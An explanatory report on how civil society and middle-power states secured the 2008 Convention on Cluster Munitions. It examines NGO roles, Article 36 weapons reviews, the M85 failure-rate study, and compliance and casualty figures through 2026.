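# Civil society and the cluster munitions campaign as a model for governing new weapons

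## What do NGOs do when rules for weapons are made?

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters many small explosive submunitions over an area. Armed forces adopted it for targets too large or too ill-defined for a single warhead. It harms civilians during an attack, when submunitions explode across a wide area regardless of who is there, and afterwards, when those that failed to explode remain on the ground. A single attack sometimes leaves thousands of them, often unmarked, and many are light enough for a child to pick up. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, 2016) describes both harms in the weapon's first significant use, during the Second World War. German aircraft dropped about 1,000 submunitions on the English port of Grimsby, and almost as many people died after the raid, trying to collect or move unexploded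 submunitions, as had died during it. By 2010, when a ban came into force, 34 countries had manufactured cluster munitions, and the remnants contaminated around 40 countries or regions.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) bans the states that join it from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions. A coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and middle-sized states secured the treaty against the wishes of the largest military powers, and campaigners have since looked to it as a model for governing newer weapons, including autonomous ones. How widely the model applies depends on what NGOs contribute when states write such rules, and on how well states police their own arsenals without their help.

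International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought, requires states to balance military necessity against humanity, mostly through general rules. States may not use weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, attack indiscriminately, or launch an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Treaties ban a few weapons by name, including chemical and biological weapons. But as the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), only the general rules govern most of the weapons states hold. Those rules are abstract, so a government that wants to keep a weapon can usually argue that the balance favours keeping it.

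The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty of 1980, gives states a standing forum for negotiating more specific rules. Its members decide by consensus, and the campaigners Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash (2012) complained that in practice this gives any one state a veto.

*The roles of civil society in the development of standards around new weapons* (Rappert, Moyes and colleagues, 2012) argues that states leave decisions about weapons to a small circle of government, military and commercial officials, and that NGOs have informally taken on work one would expect states to do. Moyes and Nash wrote the paper with Brian Rappert, a professor of science, technology and public affairs at the University of Exeter, and Anna Crowe, a former New Zealand government lawyer.

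Nash and Moyes, who co-wrote the 2012 article with two others, had a stake in its conclusions. Nash had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition (CMC), the campaign behind the 2008 treaty, which had around 400 member organisations in some 100 countries. In 2011 he and Moyes launched a British NGO called Article 36, named after the provision in an earlier treaty that obliges states to check the legality of new weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), thought the NGO filled a gap, since earlier campaigns had formed around single weapons and competed with one another for money and attention. The 2012 article is therefore partly practitioners' assessment of their own method, and its main recommendation, that NGOs should work on weapons reviews, matches Article 36's own programme. For that reason, the limits acknowledged in the article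 deserve more trust than the recommendation.

### Five roles and their limits

Rappert and colleagues divide the work of NGOs into gathering information, analysing, framing, redefining, and communicating and representing. They do not claim that every campaign needs a large coalition. Controls on blinding lasers came from expert work in existing diplomatic meetings, with fairly limited NGO involvement. Wide campaigning against nuclear weapons had not produced a treaty banning them by 2012.

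Information gathering by NGOs matters because the parties that use a weapon seldom record the harm it does. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and the United Kingdom produced no figures for civilian deaths. The NGO Iraq Body Count compiled figures, largely from media reports, and could break them down by perpetrator and type of weapon. Officials had also repeatedly given assurances that a careful weighing of military benefit against civilian risk justified cluster munitions. Yet in 2005, according to research Rappert did for the NGO Landmine Action, the British government could point to no data it had gathered on the harm they did to civilians.

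NGO figures have problems too. The once-prominent claim that 110 million mines lay in the ground was an extrapolation from limited data that people came to treat as fact. Much of the dispute over the Iraqi death toll was about what each count measured, such as whether it included people who died because hospitals and public services had collapsed. For new weapons, the problem is timing. The data that persuaded governments on landmines and cluster munitions existed only because armies had used both widely and many civilians had already suffered. When nobody has used a weapon yet, NGOs can do little more than demand technical information, as several did about submunitions that use sensors to find their targets.

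Even good data is not enough to decide whether a weapon is lawful. Connecting casualties to a particular technology also involves interpreting phrases such as "concrete and direct overall military advantage", which government officials and legal scholars read in very different ways. Rappert and colleagues suggest that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes IHL worldwide, ran into this problem with its 1997 SIrUS project, an attempt to determine which weapons cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. The project arguably relied too heavily on data to answer that question. Major Donna Marie Verchio, writing in *The Air Force Law Review* in 2001, dismissed it as well-intentioned but unnecessary.

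People also have assumptions about which injuries matter. A weapon that blasts flesh off its victim rarely causes an outcry, because explosives commonly do this in war. Burns from white phosphorus may draw far more attention, even where ordinary explosives kill more people. On this account, analysis has the most influence when it answers a question that negotiators are already asking, as a 2007 study of one submunition's failure rate did during the talks on the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM).

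Framing means settling what kind of problem a weapon poses before the argument over it begins. Rappert and colleagues list the grounds on which people have objected to weapons in the past:

- By the way it works, the weapon tends to kill or injure the wrong people (cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, nuclear weapons).
- It has a historical record of killing or injuring the wrong people (again mines and cluster munitions).
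- It injures even its intended targets in the wrong way (blinding lasers, "dum-dum" bullets).
- It damages the environment, infrastructure or economic life long after the fighting ends (landmines, uranium weapons).
- It ends up in the wrong hands (small arms, technologies with both civil and military uses).

The grounds for objecting to a weapon can change. In the 1970s, diplomats who wanted controls on cluster munitions argued that the wounds from their fragments caused unnecessary suffering. That argument barely featured in 2008, when discussion centred on civilians. A frame also has to link the harm to the technology itself, and the paper presents this link as less certain for newer systems. It notes that the problem with drones may lie in the kinds of attack they make easy, which would call for rules on conduct rather than a ban on a device.

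The article treats autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, as a future case. It raises three possible objections: sensors and algorithms would be prone to hitting the wrong people, no human might be adequately accountable for the result, and the machines might violate an assumption that humans control lethal decisions. Only the first resembles the case against cluster munitions. Moyes and Nash had already gone further that May by urging NGOs to organise for an international ban, and Carpenter, in a post on Duck of Minerva, identified their organisation as the first international NGO to call for one officially.

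Redefining, as used here, means changing how people judge weapons in general, which is broader than framing. One example is the reversed burden of proof in the cluster munition talks, where states had to argue for what the treaty should allow. The most developed example, treating weapons as if they were medical drugs, has an official precedent. After security forces widely used CS gas in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a committee appointed by the British government concluded that officials should approve such agents more like drugs than like weapons. Following this approach would mean tests before deployment that outsiders can scrutinise, published evidence and criteria, and monitoring of actual effects afterwards, much as health authorities track adverse reactions to a medicine.

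Nobody does this for weapons in general. Moyes and Nash explain that governments worry about a new medicine harming their own citizens, but expect a weapon's victims to be somewhere else. Rappert and colleagues concede that the meaning of the British committee's recommendation is debatable. They also doubt that the reversed burden of proof will carry over by itself into later negotiations, because many people in the cluster munition talks may never have noticed it.

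The distance between a weapon's makers and its victims also gives NGOs their role in communicating and representing. They publish reports, place stories in the press, brief members of parliament and lobby diplomats, bringing in the experience of people to whom the states developing the weapon do not answer. It is often unclear who gave them the mandate to represent these people. Survivors of cluster munitions took a strong and active part in the campaign, but the authors warn that any such process can turn victims into figureheads with no control over what others say in their name. There is also pressure to reduce varied experiences to what fits the current negotiation. In 2008, the focus on civilians left little room for soldiers, who had been the main concern in the 1970s.

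### What states check for themselves

Rappert and colleagues contrast this informal work with the one formal check that the law requires. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer must ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, whether it is by nature indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, and whether any other rule binding on that state prohibits it. Where no specific agreement covers the weapon, the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) adds a test against the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Answering these questions takes evidence, and Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the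 Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) lists test results, computer modelling, health assessments, environmental implications and ballistics among the things a reviewer must be able to understand, although the treaty lets a single official do the whole review.

A check of this kind comes early in a weapon's life, when it faces a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Controls on a young technology are easy to introduce but hard to justify, because the harm has not yet appeared. Once the harm is plain, money, careers, beliefs and organisations are tied to the technology, and controls have become expensive. Collingridge preferred to keep the adoption of a technology flexible so that people can change course as they learn, whereas the usual response is to try to forecast better. Rappert and colleagues conclude from this that a good weapons review would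 be open to scrutiny, draw on many kinds of expertise, and continue after the weapon enters service. NGOs face the later half of this dilemma, because their best evidence arrives when controls have become hard to impose.

The paper found that actual reviews fell well short of that standard because many states read the duty narrowly. States concentrate on whether a treaty already bans the category of weapon, and give less weight to the general rules, which are harder to interpret. Some take "weapons, means or methods" to cover only physical objects in their normal or intended use, so they may not review a cyber capability at all. Some leave the decision to military lawyers who don't have to consult doctors, engineers or any other outsiders. Most never reopen a review after seeing the weapon's effects on the battlefield, so they don't correct what the first review missed.

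States conduct nearly all of these reviews in secret. The jurist Antonio Cassese observed in 1979 that other parties cannot verify that a review took place, since Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. Rappert and colleagues knew of few if any cases in which a state had found a weapon problematic in a national review and then promoted a new international standard, or had revisited a review after evidence of unacceptable harm. Because of the secrecy, there may be cases they did not know about, and some reviews may have stopped weapons that the public never heard of.

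By one count, seven states had formal procedures for reviewing weapons whose details were public: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Denmark, France and Germany were thought to have formal procedures that were unpublished. Thirteen more states had indicated that they might review weapons in some way but had not given enough information to tell whether they did.

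The public record has improved since. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used a questionnaire to describe procedures in nine countries, including Germany, New Zealand and Switzerland, and Denmark published its regulation in 2018. By the 2012 standard, these additions raise the count from seven states to at least eleven. Using a looser standard, Jevglevskaja names twenty states that have a review process or have officially confirmed one. Seventeen of them were already among the twenty-three on the 2012 list, so most of the apparent growth reflects better evidence or easier standards of proof more than new procedures. Some entries rest on little besides the state's own claim. Russia and Italy, for example, asserted at CCW meetings that they comply.

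Two of the twenty countries, the United States and Israel, review their weapons even though they have not joined the Protocol. The other eighteen make up about one in ten of its 174 parties. Buchan still gives "fewer than 20" as the number of countries known to conduct reviews, a figure that goes back to Patrick Griffiths's 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*. The best current estimate is therefore about twenty, based on evidence at least five years old.

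Diplomats cite legal reviews far more often than states carry them out. Jevglevskaja, who attended the CCW's 2019 talks on autonomous weapons, writes that a newcomer there might think most of the governments present conducted reviews conscientiously. Several states had by then proposed better national reviews as a basis for dealing with such weapons, and the NGO Article 36 (2016) had replied that wider reviews would be welcome but insufficient. Some governments have become more open about their methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts presented their national practices to one another at a meeting Australia convened in Geneva in March 2025, the third in a series. The ICRC has also been updating its 2006 guide to reviews, partly to identify the difficulties that new technologies raise.

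Those difficulties are considerable for artificial intelligence. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, point out that AI is a set of techniques with uses from targeting to intelligence. Its legality therefore depends heavily on circumstances, and reviewers have to specify conditions of use instead of giving a yes or no. Developers retrain and update the systems after delivery, so it is unclear when a changed system counts as new. Testing cannot reliably show how an opaque model will behave in conditions that its training data did not represent, and private companies hold much of the knowledge reviewers need. Goussac and Liivoja still call reviews essential. No international body verifies military AI, and a state can give others some confidence by explaining how it conducts its reviews, even if it keeps the results secret. But reviewers apply existing law and cannot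 decide how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should prohibit. Goussac and Liivoja's argument does not depend on a campaign's interests, and it supports the central complaint of 2012.

Rappert and colleagues proposed that NGOs put pressure on the review process that all new weapons are supposed to go through, which could affect many weapons at once. Far more money goes to developing weapons than to documenting what they do, and campaigning against each new technology in turn would exhaust the few organisations that do this work. Rappert and colleagues thought an international body to scrutinise new weapons was politically implausible. The CCW gave NGOs relatively good access, but they expected its reliance on consensus to keep it from adopting much. In the short term, they thought, NGOs would probably have to raise concerns in public and hope that a better forum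 eventually followed. Rappert and colleagues also warned that new technologies attract the press and the public, and may draw attention and money away from older weapons that are already doing severe harm.

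## How did the campaign win a ban in 2008?

Governments eventually found a better forum for banning cluster munitions, but it took more than thirty years. Seven governments proposed a ban in 1974 and thirteen repeated the call two years later, without result. By the time NGOs took up the issue again, the campaign against anti-personnel landmines had shown that a ban could be negotiated in a separate forum. A weak CCW protocol on mines had frustrated the governments that wanted a ban, so in 1996 Canada led them into separate negotiations where no single state could block a decision. An NGO coalition worked alongside them, and the Mine Ban Treaty followed in 1997. In *Breaking New Ground*, Docherty (2009) treats the cluster munition talks as an adaptation of that model, with NGOs taking a more direct part in the negotiations. Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer and Human Rights Watch researcher,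 lobbied governments throughout those talks.

### From Lebanon to Oslo

NATO's use of cluster munitions in Kosovo and Serbia in 1999 revived the issue. After American and British forces used about two million submunitions in Iraq in 2003, NGOs from the landmine movement agreed to campaign together and launched the CMC in The Hague that November. According to *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a history by the campaign's own monitoring project, The Monitor, the coalition at first called for a moratorium on use rather than a ban. Its efforts in the CCW from 2004 to 2006 achieved very little. It had more success with individual governments. Belgium passed the first national ban in February 2006, and Norway declared a moratorium that June.

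In July and August 2006, Israel fired about four million submunitions into southern Lebanon, most of them in the last 72 hours of the war, when it knew a ceasefire was coming. UN officials first estimated that a million had failed to explode, and deminers later halved that estimate. CMC members quickly documented the harm, which made it harder for governments to argue that existing law was enough.

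At the CCW's review conference that November, 26 states supported a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and others opposed it, which was enough to block it under the consensus rule. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start negotiations elsewhere. The war in Lebanon three months earlier had already given governments a reason to act, and the CCW's failure justified doing so outside the convention.

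Norway formed a small organising group with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and, later, the Holy See. In February 2007, 49 states met in Oslo, and 46 of them committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. Attendance grew to 67 states in Lima that May and 138 in Vienna in December. The Wellington meeting in February 2008 settled which draft the final negotiations would start from. 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

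### What leaving the CCW changed

The Oslo Process, as these negotiations became known, drew in different states. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, notes that most governments at the first meeting were from developed countries. Many that joined later were from developing countries, including some where submunitions still lay in the ground and some that did not belong to the CCW. These later participants generally cared more about the weapon's effects than its military uses. Borrie, a UN disarmament researcher and former New Zealand diplomat, had followed both sets of talks from the inside.

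Decisions in Dublin no longer needed everyone's consent. The rules made the organisers' draft the basis for negotiation, and a state that wanted to change it needed the support of two-thirds of the participating governments, or 72 out of 107. Among the participants, resistance to a broad ban came mainly from a loose, self-described "like-minded" group, mostly military allies of the United States. The Monitor names fourteen of them, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Any one of the fourteen could have stopped the treaty in the CCW, but in Dublin they would have needed 58 more votes to amend it. Delegates knew the conference could hold a vote, although it never did.

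This procedure gave the organisers considerable power. They revised the draft after each meeting according to their own judgement of where opinion lay. To participate fully in Dublin, a state first had to endorse the Wellington declaration, which adopted that draft as the starting point. The like-minded states complained that the process had not treated their views in a balanced way. The CCW, by contrast, usually put disputed words in square brackets until everyone agreed. In early 2008, its one-page working definition of a cluster munition contained 40 square brackets.

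NGOs had official observer status, so they could speak in formal sessions as well as lobby outside them. The CMC brought 284 campaigners from 61 countries to Dublin, including more than a dozen survivors of cluster munitions and landmines, but only a few could sit in the conference chamber. Some of those outside, who relied on daily briefings and gossip, accused their own negotiators of conceding too much on the definition of a cluster munition.

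### Reversing the burden of proof

In the Oslo declaration, states promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording left open whether the treaty would cover all cluster munitions or only some. If it covered only some, supporters of a ban would have had to show, type by type, which munitions caused such harm.

The organisers' drafts gradually shifted the burden of proof to states that wanted exemptions. The Lima text banned cluster munitions as a category but exempted those whose submunitions detect and engage individual targets. The Vienna text removed the phrase about unacceptable harm from the definition and replaced the exemption with blanks, which states could fill by making the case that a particular kind of munition should stay legal.

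Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued in Vienna that accurate and reliable munitions should be exempt, citing the ICRC's criticism of inaccurate and unreliable ones. The ICRC objected that it had been describing the faults of nearly all existing cluster munitions, not proposing a test for exemptions. By the end of the meeting, delegates had filled two of the three blanks with less contentious items such as flares and smoke munitions. Any other weapon that a state hoped to keep had to fit the third, paragraph 2(c).

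In Dublin, New Zealand's ambassador Don MacKay questioned the sponsors of each remaining proposal about its effects on civilians, in meetings open to NGOs and the ICRC. Borrie writes that many in the room saw most of the proposed criteria as attempts to justify keeping weapons that particular states already held. A weapon stayed banned unless states agreed to exempt it. If the talks had started from a list of weapons to prohibit, a state could have protected its own by blocking agreement that they were harmful.

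### The M85 study

The most important proposed exemption was for submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, a backup meant to detonate any that fail to explode on impact. Several manufacturers and governments claimed that these submunitions had failure rates below 1% or 2% in tests. They proposed banning only submunitions that lacked the mechanism or, in another version, those that exceeded a fixed failure rate such as 1%. Specialists widely regarded the M85, an Israeli design also made under licence in other countries, as the most reliable submunition of this type.

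In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared the weapon's test results with what it had left behind in Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO that clears mines. In Norwegian trials in 2006, 104 of 9,408 M85s failed to explode, a rate of 1.11%. British commanders who used the weapon in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a rate of 0.74%.

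Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers estimated the failure rate from what was left on the ground. They used the metal parts of the artillery shells to estimate how many had opened over a site, then multiplied that number by the 49 submunitions in each shell. They compared the total with the number of unexploded submunitions, or duds, that clearance teams had found. Of 19 confirmed M85 sites, they examined six in detail, and three yielded firm failure rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

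One of these strikes, near the village of Aytarun, involved at most four shells, or 196 submunitions. At a failure rate of 1%, it should have left about two duds. The researchers accounted for at least 19, and the landowner had been unable to use the land since the war. In Iraq, Britain fired 102,802 M85s, which would mean about 760 duds at the failure rate its commanders assumed and more than 10,000 at 10%.

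The sample was not random. Clearance organisations had reported these sites because they contained duds, so the sample excluded any strike that left none. A different organisation briefly surveyed another site and estimated a rate of only 1.5–3%, though it recommended a fuller search. But King and colleagues also excluded shells that had not opened properly, and including them would have raised the figure at one site from 12.2% to 25%. The true average in Lebanon may have been below 10%, but the selection of sites can hardly explain 19 duds where the test rate would imply two.

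The trials had also barely tested the self-destruct mechanism. They took place on hard, flat gravel, where nearly every submunition exploded on impact. Only 35 of the 9,408 needed this backup, and it worked in 26 of them. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. In combat, submunitions land in soft soil or catch in trees, so more of them need the backup. The M85's backup also could not work unless the submunition had armed correctly, and it used the same detonator as the main fuze. A treaty based on a failure rate would therefore have depended on tests that could not predict the harm and were run by the governments that wanted to keep the weapon.

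Borrie reports that the study's presentation in Vienna made a strong impression. Some governments kept proposing exemptions for munitions with self-destruct mechanisms until the Dublin conference, but they could no longer rely on the test figures alone. Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2025), a re-release of the study with its text unchanged, maintains that no cluster munition now on the market or in development significantly alters the study's conclusions.

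### What the treaty bans

The final text defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms, and it bans the submunitions too. It excludes flares, smoke and chaff, munitions designed solely for air defence, and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. Article 2(2)(c) also excludes any weapon that meets all five of its conditions. Docherty explains that the conditions on number, weight and targeting limit the area a weapon affects, and that the two required electronic features address duds. The minimum weight, which Norway proposed with the CMC's support, keeps manufacturers from packing in many tiny submunitions.

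The table applies the conditions to the SMArt-155, a German artillery shell whose submunitions use sensors to find armoured vehicles, and to a shell carrying M85s.

| Condition in Article 2(2)(c) | SMArt-155 | Shell with M85s |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Yes: two | No: 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Yes | No: 292 g |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | No: it explodes on impact |
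| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | No: a burning delay fuse |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | No |
| Result | Not a cluster munition | Banned |

Negotiators based the treaty's conditions entirely on a weapon's design rather than its claimed failure rate, which outsiders could not check. The M85 fails every condition, and would do so even if it never produced a dud.

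The treaty exempted some weapons without proof that they were reliable. By 2009, experts thought only three existing weapons met the conditions, and only one of them, the American SADARM, had been used in combat. King and colleagues had warned that sensor-fuzed munitions cost too much to test in statistically useful numbers. The better argument for the exemption is that these weapons carry few submunitions. At a 10% failure rate, ten SMArt-155 shells would leave two duds on average, while ten shells carrying M85 submunitions would leave 49.

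### The price of agreement

A dispute over joint military operations, an issue diplomats called interoperability, nearly prevented agreement. The draft treaty prohibited helping anyone use cluster munitions, so American allies feared that their soldiers could be prosecuted if American forces used the weapons in a shared operation. The United States was outside the talks but pressed its allies on the issue. Borrie (2012), in *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, finds support in leaked American diplomatic cables for the view that the United States created the issue to slow its allies' move towards a ban.

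The compromise, Article 21, lets a state party take part in operations with states outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions, but the ban on assisting such use remains. Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, reads the article to mean that troops who need an ally's firepower and have no control over its weapons do not breach the treaty if the ally uses cluster munitions (*Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations). They may not ask the ally to do what they themselves are forbidden to do. States parties must also tell their allies about these obligations, try to discourage them from using the weapon and encourage them to join the treaty.

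The CMC strongly criticised the article as ambiguous. Britain had wanted more, including explicit permission to host foreign forces that kept cluster munitions at bases on its territory. Many states rejected this as a loophole, and Britain accepted a text without that permission. The treaty therefore leaves unclear whether a state party may allow foreign stockpiles on its soil. On 28 May, the CMC tried one last time to tighten the wording, but Canada refused further changes and the conference president would not reopen the text.

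The larger drawback was that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out. Stephen Mull, a State Department official, argued during the Dublin conference that a treaty could not solve the problem without the major users and producers. The objection was serious, because the treaty would not bind the states most likely to use the weapon on a large scale. But waiting for them had produced no ban in the CCW, where they could block one. Docherty records that more than two-thirds of the countries that used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions attended at least some of the meetings. The treaty also led some important owners, including Britain and France, to give up weapons they had wanted to keep.

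### How much of this was the NGOs' doing?

Bolton and Nash (2010), in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, attribute the treaty to a partnership between medium-sized wealthy states and NGOs. The states provided money, diplomatic support and a place at the negotiating table, while the NGOs supplied field research, technical expertise, lobbying and publicity. They argue that such coalitions, which lack military and economic power, do best when they reframe the debate, publicise credible data, shift the burden of proof and combine private persuasion with media pressure. The campaign fits this account, but Bolton and Nash derived their conditions from it, so it cannot also test them. Here again, Nash was assessing his own campaign.

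The war in Lebanon is the strongest rival explanation. Riordan writes that, in many cases, views on the need for a treaty changed purely because of what happened there. The timing supports this, since three years of CMC lobbying in the CCW had achieved little before the war. Yet heavy use of cluster munitions in Southeast Asia, Kosovo and Iraq had not led to a ban, and after Lebanon the CCW still refused to negotiate one. Belgium's ban, which came before the war, is the best evidence that campaigning alone could change a government's policy. In *Banning Evil*, Garcia (2012) credits it to NGOs, which overcame strong resistance from arms manufacturers. But Belgium did not lead the Oslo Process, so its ban does not show that campaigning alone could have produced a treaty.

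Norway's part is harder to separate from that of the NGOs. Its foreign ministry paid for the M85 study, and a state research institute helped to write it. The ministry also funded *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the campaign based on more than 90 interviews. *Unacceptable Harm* argues that money from Norway and other governments for independent research helped to change how states discussed the weapon. NGOs and international organisations had also encouraged Norway to start the process. The main accounts of the campaign come from participants or people close to it, who had reason to value the partnership.

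Doubts about the weapons' military value also made the ban easier for governments to accept. Armed forces had developed cluster munitions largely for use against massed Cold War armies, and experts at an ICRC meeting in April 2007 found no answer to growing scepticism about whether they were still useful. On the day the Dublin conference opened, several retired British generals urged their government in *The Times* to give up its stocks. Nine days later Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all its cluster munitions. Military doubts cannot fully explain Britain's decision, because its negotiators had fought until the last days to keep a helicopter-fired rocket. Brown also faced heavy press coverage and well-organised lobbying, and the public record does not show which of these pressures was decisive.

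A comparison of two sets of talks at the Dublin conference suggests that access and evidence helped NGOs shape the text. MacKay negotiated the definition of a cluster munition in open meetings, where NGOs and technical experts could challenge each claim, and the result was close to a complete ban. The Swiss ambassador who led the talks on joint military operations limited them to fewer than 20 delegations, and the CMC lost on that issue. The comparison is imperfect because joint operations also affected the alliance with the United States, on which governments were least willing to compromise and field data on duds had little bearing.

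The landmine campaign is the closest parallel, and it succeeded under much the same conditions: large numbers of civilians had already been injured, a government was willing to lead, NGOs had organised a coalition, and no state could veto the negotiations. Because the two campaigns had so much in common, comparing them does not show which of these conditions a new campaign could succeed without.

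## Has the ban held, and has the method worked on other weapons?

States that joined the CCM have almost entirely kept to it, but the treaty has not stopped outsiders from using, making and supplying cluster munitions. In 2025 it also lost a member for the first time.

### What members have done

The treaty has had 112 states parties since Vanuatu's membership took effect on 1 March 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM* (2026). Another twelve states have signed without ratifying. Campaigners often cite the combined total of 124 countries, but the full prohibitions bind only the 112 states parties. Membership has grown slowly. Between the 2021 and 2026 review conferences, Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu joined and Lithuania left.

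The UN General Assembly votes each year on a resolution supporting the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 144 to 148 votes in favour from 2021 to 2023, 121 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. The 2024 drop overstates the loss of support, because many governments missed the final vote. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) records 139 votes in favour in committee a month earlier. In 2025 the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, alongside Russia. But voting in favour commits a government to little. China and Thailand regularly do so, yet China still produces cluster munitions and Thailand used them in 2025.

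Members have made the most progress in destroying their stockpiles. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual monitoring report, lists 42 members that have destroyed everything they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. That is about ninety times as many submunitions as American and British forces used in Iraq in 2003. No member has a declared stockpile left to destroy, and only six keep live munitions for training and research. Armies would probably have scrapped some of these weapons anyway, since many were old. But destruction is hard to reverse, and it prevents governments from lending the weapons to allies.

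Clearing land has been slower. Members released 114 square kilometres in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, but that figure includes land that surveyors ruled safe without clearing it, and teams destroyed fewer remnants than the year before. Only Bosnia and Herzegovina finished clearance between 2021 and 2026, and members have asked for 22 deadline extensions. Remnants still contaminate 29 countries and territories, 11 of them members, compared with around 40 countries and regions in 2010. Money is a growing problem because the United States froze foreign aid in February 2025 and then ended grants, which cut clearance capacity in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan.

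No state party is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining the treaty, according to the campaign's press release on the 2026 findings (Mines Action Canada, 2026). The most serious doubt concerns Mali. In May 2026 its armed forces announced airstrikes on armed groups at two places in the north. Photographs and video from one of the sites show unexploded submunitions and part of a Russian-made bomb that holds 565 of them. Mine Action Review's *Mali* finds that the time and place match a strike the armed forces claimed, although no independent investigators have been able to work in the area. Mali rejects the allegation. Russia's Africa Corps, which supports the Malian army, may have supplied or dropped the bombs. Mine Action Review considers that Mali would have broken the treaty either way, because it is responsible for foreign forces it contracts.

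### Use and supply outside the treaty

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions. None of them is a member of the convention banning the weapons. Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026, and The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports three attacks that killed at least eight people. Thailand used them in its border conflict with Cambodia in 2025. Heng Ratana, who heads Cambodia's mine clearance agency, estimates in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) that Thailand used six to seven million submunitions. That would exceed the roughly four million that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006, but the estimate comes from one side of the conflict. The Monitor could not verify allegations against Israel, Pakistan,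 the United States or the Houthi movement in Yemen.

UN News (2025) reported that eighteen countries have stopped producing the weapon, and all of them except Argentina have joined the treaty. Eighteen others still produce it or reserve the right to, and the Monitor found evidence of recent production in nine: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Israel is a particular setback for the campaign. It had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, which looked like restraint by a state outside the treaty. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

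The war in Ukraine has also revived the trade. The United States has had a moratorium on exports since 2009, which Congress renews each year. President Joe Biden bypassed it under a law that lets a president approve military aid as vital to American security. Between July 2023 and October 2024 his administration made at least seven transfers to Ukraine without disclosing the quantities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the treaty, restated their opposition to the weapon in July 2023, but the transfers went ahead. North Korea has also supplied cluster munitions to Russia.

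In August 2026 the State Department told Congress it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more munitions, containing over ten million submunitions. Most are artillery shells of a type the American military retired in 1994. The plan involves a Bulgarian company, although Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids members to assist a transfer.

It is hard to know how much worse this record would be without the treaty. *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs*, which the NGO Article 36 wrote five years after the treaty came into force, argued that the ban had made use much less likely and that condemnation would eventually end it. That forecast has so far been wrong for states outside the treaty. Ten countries used cluster munitions in the treaty's first 15 years, all of them non-members. This fits the idea that membership restrains governments, but governments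 with no plans to use the weapon were also the most likely to join. Britain and France are stronger evidence of restraint, because both had wanted to keep some of these munitions and both have armed Ukraine without sending any.

### What the casualty figures measure

The Monitor recorded 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 240% over 2024. The 2025 total is the second-highest annual figure the Monitor has recorded, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and remnants caused 117. At least 927 of the casualties were in Ukraine, 902 from attacks and 25 from remnants.

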